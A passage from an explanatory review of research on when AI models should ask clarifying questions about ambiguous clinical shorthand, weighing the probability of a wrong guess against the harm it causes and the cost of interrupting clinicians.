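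| Order | Removed by "MS" | Removed by "CP" |
|---|---|---|
| "MS" first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "CP" first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The assistant should ask about "MS" first. The two averages add up to the full 1.0, so the method accounts for all the uncertainty it measured. However, it generates the meanings of each phrase independently, so it can't reflect that in a real note, "MS" is more likely to mean mitral stenosis if "CP" means chest pain.

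Lee and colleagues also applied ShaQ to staged interviews between doctors and patients, one remark at a time. It flagged "pretty dark" in a patient's description of their phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in it. It also flagged "a bit feverish", which could mean feeling warm or having a measured fever. The published examples were selected from spoken conversations and don't involve clinical abbreviations. The researchers didn't count missed ambiguities or false alarms in the interviews, but they did measure detection on AmbigQA, where the AUROC was 0.66.

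### Choosing a question by what it would settle

An assistant that has found the ambiguous word still has to choose a question. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) used disagreement between models to create training examples of when to ask and what to ask. Five different models answer a request, and software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. An entropy of at least 0.45 counts as a vote for asking. A separate model checks whether the request lacks important information, and another model decides if the two votes conflict.

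If the decision is to ask, a model proposes three questions and simulates a user's reply to each. The five models then answer again. The best question is the one that reduces the entropy most:

Information gain = entropy before the reply − entropy after the reply

The researchers used about 10,000 examples made this way to train one model with eight billion parameters, so the final assistant doesn't need to run five models each time. Before a final round of training, 55% of the model's questions on one test set targeted the right missing detail, compared with 43% when questions weren't chosen by information gain.

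The results on when to ask are less impressive. The trained model decided correctly 82%, 87% and 65% of the time on three general test sets. The 87% was on a set called IN3, where the published scores imply that 95 of the 108 requests were vague, so always asking would have been right 88% of the time.

Disagreement between models is also an unreliable sign of ambiguity in shorthand. Five models might give five different meanings for "AVSS" because none of them recognizes the term, although it is clear to the doctors who use it. They might all expand "MS" as multiple sclerosis because that is the most common meaning, and their agreement wouldn't trigger a question. The extra check of the request may catch some of these cases, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the method on clinical text.

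### Referring difficult questions to a person

When software processes records with nobody present, a detector can't get an immediate reply, but it could refer a doubtful item to a person. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* shows how much this is needed. Claude models answered 232 questions for a heart registry using the records of 25 patients. Before the test, experienced staff sorted the questions into six types by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. These are the results for the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

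| Type of question | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Whether the patient had a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Test results and measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

The models were told to decline when unsure, but they declined only 43 of 4,214 times (1%). They gave about nine wrong answers for every question they declined. They declined more often on harder questions, but only 4.9% of the time even on questions about the timing of events.

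The study suggests training models to decline when unsure, so that a person can take over, but it didn't test this. Its results point to the simpler option of always referring certain types of question. Clinical interpretation and timing made up 17% of the 157 questions but about half of the errors, if each question counts equally. A hospital could send both types to staff regardless of the model's confidence. It could also keep a short list of abbreviations that an assistant must never guess.

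Many of these errors may not come from ambiguous shorthand like "MS". Two trained people answered every question independently and agreed about 98% of the time, so most questions had an answer that a careful reader could find. The models got a patient's arrival time right only 20% of the time, and the records could contain several conflicting times. The models needed to compare the documents more carefully, and asking a user might not have helped.

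The study proposes using human disagreement to tell these situations apart. If experts agree but a model's answers vary, the model should spend longer on the record. If the experts disagree too, the model should give several defensible answers. The researchers couldn't test this because they hadn't recorded how often people agreed on each type of question. Two of the four researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. The 62% figure is especially uncertain because the study had only 25 patients and four timing questions.

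## Decision rules that weigh a question against its cost

A detector can estimate how likely an expansion is to be wrong, but whether to interrupt a doctor also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Decision theory combines this probability and the potential harm in the *value of information*, which is how much an answer would improve a decision on average, before subtracting the burden of getting it.

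### The basic rule

Suppose an assistant's leading sense for an abbreviation has a probability *p* of being right. A wrong guess causes a loss *L*, and a question costs *c* in the user's time and attention. If the user always knows the answer, guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and asking costs *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose an assistant is 98% sure that "MS" in a drug order means morphine. In invented units, giving the wrong drug would do 1,000 units of harm and asking a question would do 5. Guessing would do 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of harm on average, so the assistant should ask, even though it is almost certainly right. In a summary, where a mistake might do only 10 units of harm, guessing would do 0.2 on average, so the assistant should guess.

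Under this rule, the assistant asks whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 99.5% for the order and 50% for the summary. A single confidence threshold can't suit both. With a threshold of 90%, the assistant would guess at the shorthand in this order when it should ask, and it would ask about a summary even if it was 85% sure and a mistake would hardly matter.

*CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that receive ambiguous instructions, proves that asking is the best choice only if the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. The proof assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate and that a reply always resolves the ambiguity, and neither assumption is safe in a hospital.

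A question is also worthless if the answer would change nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes this point with a similar formula. If a drug name contains "SA", the doctor's reply would change the wording of a note but not the tablet, so *L* is zero and even a quick question isn't worth asking.

Using one value of *L* treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose "MS" is 90% likely to mean morphine. Giving morphine to someone who needed magnesium has a loss of 1,000 units, and the opposite mistake has a loss of 100. Guessing morphine then has an average loss of 100 (0.1 × 1,000), while guessing magnesium has an average loss of 90 (0.9 × 100). Magnesium is the better guess even though it is the less likely meaning, but both guesses are far worse than asking a question with a loss of 5.

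### When the assistant is too sure

The rule fails if the assistant's probability is wrong. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.999 in the drug order when the true figure is 0.98. It calculates an expected loss of 1 unit from guessing, so it guesses. The true expected loss is 20 units, 15 more than from asking. This failure is realistic because many models overstate their confidence.

Poor calibration does no harm in the low-stakes summary, because any probability above 50% leads to the same decision. For the order, the assistant has to distinguish 98% from 99.5%, or 20 errors from 5 in every 1,000 orders, and a hospital would need a great many checked examples to measure that difference.

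A simpler safeguard is to cap the probability at the accuracy the hospital has measured on similar orders. With a cap of 98%, the assistant would ask whenever the harm from a mistake would exceed 250 units, however high its own probability estimate was. For the most dangerous drugs, this has the same effect as a short list of abbreviations that the assistant must never guess.

### Users who can't answer

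Now suppose the user can answer only with probability *a*, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess. The expected cost of asking becomes:

*c* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*L*

Asking has a lower expected loss than guessing when *a*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. In the drug order, that means *a* must exceed 5/20, or 0.25. The doctor who typed the order will easily meet this threshold, but a patient reading a stranger's note may not. In that case, the assistant should list the possible senses and say who wrote the note, so that the patient can ask that person.

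A user who answers wrongly is more dangerous than one who admits not knowing. If a share *e* of the answers are wrong and the assistant accepts them all, asking pays only when:

*a*(1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *c*

In the drug order, even a user who always replies must answer incorrectly less than 1.5% of the time. The prescriber probably meets that standard, but a colleague guessing from the same note won't.

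### Stated assumptions

A stated assumption helps only if the reader checks it. Let *s* be the small cost of reading it, and *r* the chance that the reader would catch a wrong assumption in time. The expected cost is *s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L*, leaving out the effort of correcting the mistake. This table uses *p* = 0.98, *c* = 5 and *s* = 1:

| What the assistant does | Drug order (*L* = 1,000) | Low-stakes summary (*L* = 10) |
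|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 20 | 0.2 |
| Asks someone who always knows | 5 | 5 |
| Asks someone who knows one time in ten | 23 | 5.2 |
| States an assumption that the reader would correct half the time | 11 | 1.1 |

In the order, stating the assumption is better than guessing silently if readers would catch more than 5% of errors, but it is better than asking the prescriber only if readers would catch more than 80%. Stating the assumption is therefore a good choice when nobody who knows the answer is available, but a poor substitute for asking a doctor who is still at the keyboard.

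Silent guessing is the better choice for the summary only because *L* is so low. If other staff will copy the summary into later notes, a wrong diagnosis could stay in the patient's record for years, as it did for the patient whose cleft palate was recorded as cerebral palsy. In that case, *L* for the summary should be closer to *L* for the order.

### A test that included medical diagnosis

Researchers have built assistants that apply such rules, though apparently not to clinical abbreviations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate all the quantities itself, without extra training:

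1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might mean or need.
2. It proposes several questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts the possible answers and works out how each would change its probabilities.
4. It calculates how much better its best decision would become on average, and subtracts the cost of the question.
5. If the best result is above zero, it asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it decides.

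The rule was tested on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, predicting which flight a traveller would choose, and buying a product from a vague request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal earned 1, so the rule could justify more questions about a patient than about an animal.

The diagnosis task had 15 possible diseases and used real conversations between doctors and patients. These are the results when each question cost 0.01 points:

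| Method | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 6% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 53% | 6.3 | 37% | 6.4 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 65% | 6.5 | 30% | 9.3 |
| Always ask 10 questions | 78% | 10 | 30% | 10 |
| Value of information | 78% | 8.1 | 55% | 7.6 |

With GPT-4.1, the rule was as accurate as always asking 10 questions but needed about two fewer. With Gemini, it was far more accurate than the other methods, probably because it also chose better questions.

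In one published case of abdominal pain, the method with a 90% threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information rule kept asking, because a correct diagnosis was worth much more than avoiding another question, and it correctly diagnosed constipation.

Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a comparison using Gemini on the animal and diagnosis tasks, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest of five question costs. At the highest cost, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0.

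An assistant that accurately estimated the value of its questions would have stopped asking, so the model must have overestimated that value. Inaccurate probabilities may be the cause, since the models were less well calibrated on diagnosis than on animals. Questions are most disruptive on a busy ward, so a hospital should test for over-asking before it trusts such a rule.

### Asking less without losing accuracy

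A newer system, REVOIR, also accounts for whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested it on ambiguous trivia questions and in a simulated household, where it had to cook meals that suited a user's unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk.

In the household, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. That was about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked, and 13 to 15 points more than one trained for the task, which asked roughly five times as many questions.

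REVOIR did better than always asking only when it was given examples of users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as always asking, but with 11 times fewer questions. The reduction in questions is therefore the firmer result, and it may also be the more useful one for a hospital, since staff would get the same quality of work with far fewer interruptions.

In the trivia test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. With a small Llama model and the largest allowance for questions, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. This supports showing a doctor a draft with its assumptions marked, as long as nobody acts on the draft before the doctor has read it.

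The simulated users checked every answer against what they had meant, which real readers may not do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read some of the conversations in the role of the user, with the intended meaning in front of them. These readers accepted 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulated user had rejected. Some of those rejections were too strict, but in six cases the answer looked satisfactory and still conflicted with the intended meaning. A doctor could likewise miss the error in a fluent summary that says "multiple sclerosis".

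In the version where its answer was final, REVOIR was still the most accurate method when inattentive users gave replies like "Just go with your best guess" one time in five. These replies were unhelpful but not false, so the test doesn't cover the more dangerous case of a user who answers wrongly.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several meanings in one reply. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. Its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. If an abbreviation has two or three plausible senses and the user can easily pick the right one, listing them may be better than asking.

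### Badly chosen questions can be worse than none

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, set up a shopping game in which a customer might say "that jacket" when several are in view. The assistant gained a point for identifying the right item, lost a point for a wrong one and lost 0.1 points for each question.

Without training for the game, Qwen 2.5 7B asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and in only 26% of the ambiguous ones. It averaged 0.49 points, less than the 0.58 it would have got by never asking. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, and didn't clarify anything.

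The researchers then trained the model to imitate an ideal player that knew the right item, which raised its average to 0.94. They froze this trained model and added a small separate program that learned, from the points it earned, whether to use the model's drafted question or its drafted answer. The average stayed at 0.94, so nearly all of the gain came from the imitation. In over 99% of its decisions, the program followed the simple rule of asking as long as more than one item was still possible.

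That agrees with the basic rule. A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, so guessing between two equally likely jackets loses an average of 1 point compared with answering correctly, while asking a question loses 0.1. But the game listed the possible items, with only one in the clear cases. An assistant for clinical notes would first have to rule out the implausible meanings itself.

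### When in a task to ask

A question also loses value as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI agents 84 office, software and tool-using tasks with a key detail missing, and then supplied the detail at different points. The table shows results from one of their three collections, as the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

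| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal late was almost useless, because the agent had already built the wrong thing. Details about inputs stayed somewhat useful until about halfway. The groups have only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

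On the paper's software tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still completed 71%, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The abstract makes the stronger claim that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking, but these results don't support that as a general rule.

Gulati and colleagues suggest an upper limit for the value of a late answer:

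value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*)

Here *C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. In the "MS" order, an answer is worth 20 units at the start. If *C* reaches 0.75, the limit on that value falls to 5 units, which only offsets the burden of asking, so the agent gains nothing by asking. Once a nurse has given the drug, an answer comes too late to prevent the mistake, although it may help staff treat the patient.

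When the agents could ask questions on their own, they usually asked too late, if at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

An assistant that drafts a discharge letter, a medicine list and a referral from one note should establish what "MS" means before it writes any of them. It should probably read the record before asking, because the next page may contain a heart scan that makes the meaning clear.

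### How people weigh doubt and cost

People also ask more when mistakes have worse consequences, though the increase is smaller than the rule recommends. In one of two experiments on this in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's taste was unknown, people tended to list all the drinks if there were four, but were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if there were eight.

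In the other experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask after an ambiguous instruction. A mistake could be minor, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some uncertainty, compared with none, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. More uncertainty made no clear difference. Making the possible mistake more serious added only about 4 points.

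The researchers explain these choices with *expected regret*, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the "MS" order, expected regret is (0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × 1,000) = 20, the same figure as in the basic rule. In their model of the bar experiment, people become steadily more likely to ask as expected regret rises above a threshold, rather than switching from guessing to asking at an exact point.

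These situations were imagined, so nobody faced the consequences of a wrong guess. If doctors and nurses behave similarly, they will notice that an order is unclear but pay too little attention to whether it is for morphine or a vitamin. Software can multiply by *L* every time, so an assistant could improve on human habits in this part of the decision.

### Questions that users ignore

The strongest practical objection to frequent questions is that people will stop reading them. Hospitals have seen this with the warnings that pop up when a doctor prescribes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these warnings. A later hospital study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors overrode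 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions, and that override rates had stayed high for 20 years.

Many alert overrides are correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. A high override rate may therefore reflect poor alerts rather than careless doctors. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that doctors who routinely dismiss false alarms may also dismiss a true one.

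*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines or cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

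If questions behaved like these reminders, asking several at once could make all of them worthless. Suppose a doctor always answers a single question, and each extra question cuts the chance of an answer by 30%. With four questions the chance is 34% (0.7³), and with five it is 24% (0.7⁴). That is below the 25% needed in the "MS" order, so none of the five would be worth asking.

This calculation is only a warning, because the study compared clinicians who differed in other ways, and accepting a reminder isn't the same as answering a question. Ancker and colleagues also cite a conflicting systematic review, which found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Their own study found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders, and no effect from the number of patients they saw.

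A clarifying question also differs from most alerts because it asks for information that the doctor has and the assistant needs to finish a task the doctor requested. A standard warning often tells doctors something they already know. Questions about real ambiguities may therefore fare better than alerts, but these studies didn't test them.

The findings still suggest that the assistant should save its questions for the mistakes that would do the most harm and never ask the same thing twice about the same entry. In the New York study, about a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. A question about "MS" should therefore appear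 while the doctor is writing the order that contains it.

An assistant deciding whether to ask should also take into account how the question affects other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent that finds a missing fact by searching leaves that person free to help with something else, and an agent waiting for a reply can carry on with other work. Users could also limit how much effort they spend on questions, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) studies how to train assistants to work within that limit.

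Nobody yet knows how many questions are too many. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* found little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers will tolerate. Hospitals have tried remedies such as ranking alerts by severity, but according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, only single-site studies have shown them to be feasible. A hospital that introduces an assistant should track the share of its questions that staff answer, and cut the least useful questions if that share starts to fall.

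### Putting a number on harm

The other main objection is that nobody knows the value of *L*. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that there is no obvious common scale for comparing an answer that wastes someone's time with an action that may be irreversible. A hospital has the same problem comparing a few seconds of a doctor's time with a patient getting the wrong drug. Dong and colleagues simply chose to weight diagnoses over animals 10 to 1.

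Fortunately, the rule doesn't need an exact figure. If the user can answer, it needs only a judgement about whether a mistake is worse than a question by more than a certain factor, 1/(1 − *p*):

| Probability that the leading sense is right | Ask if a mistake is worse than a question by more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99.5% | 200 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

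An assistant that is 98% confident in its reading should still ask if a wrong guess would be more than 50 times as bad as a short question. Two doctors may disagree about whether giving the wrong drug is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad, but both should want the assistant to ask. They may disagree about whether it should ask in milder cases, such as an unclear diagnosis in a list of past illnesses. A hospital could have a group of doctors, nurses and pharmacists sort uses of shorthand into a few broad levels of harm, then test whether staff can tolerate the resulting number of questions.

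Error reports can help with the sorting by showing which abbreviations lead to the most harm, but they can't supply *L* directly because they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

The catch rate from older orders is a poor guide to how many of the assistant's mistakes someone would stop, so it is a weak reason to lower *L*. A pharmacist or nurse caught the mistake in most of the MEDMARX reports, but a pharmacist who sees "morphine sulfate 4 mg" on a screen in place of "MS" has no reason to phone the doctor.
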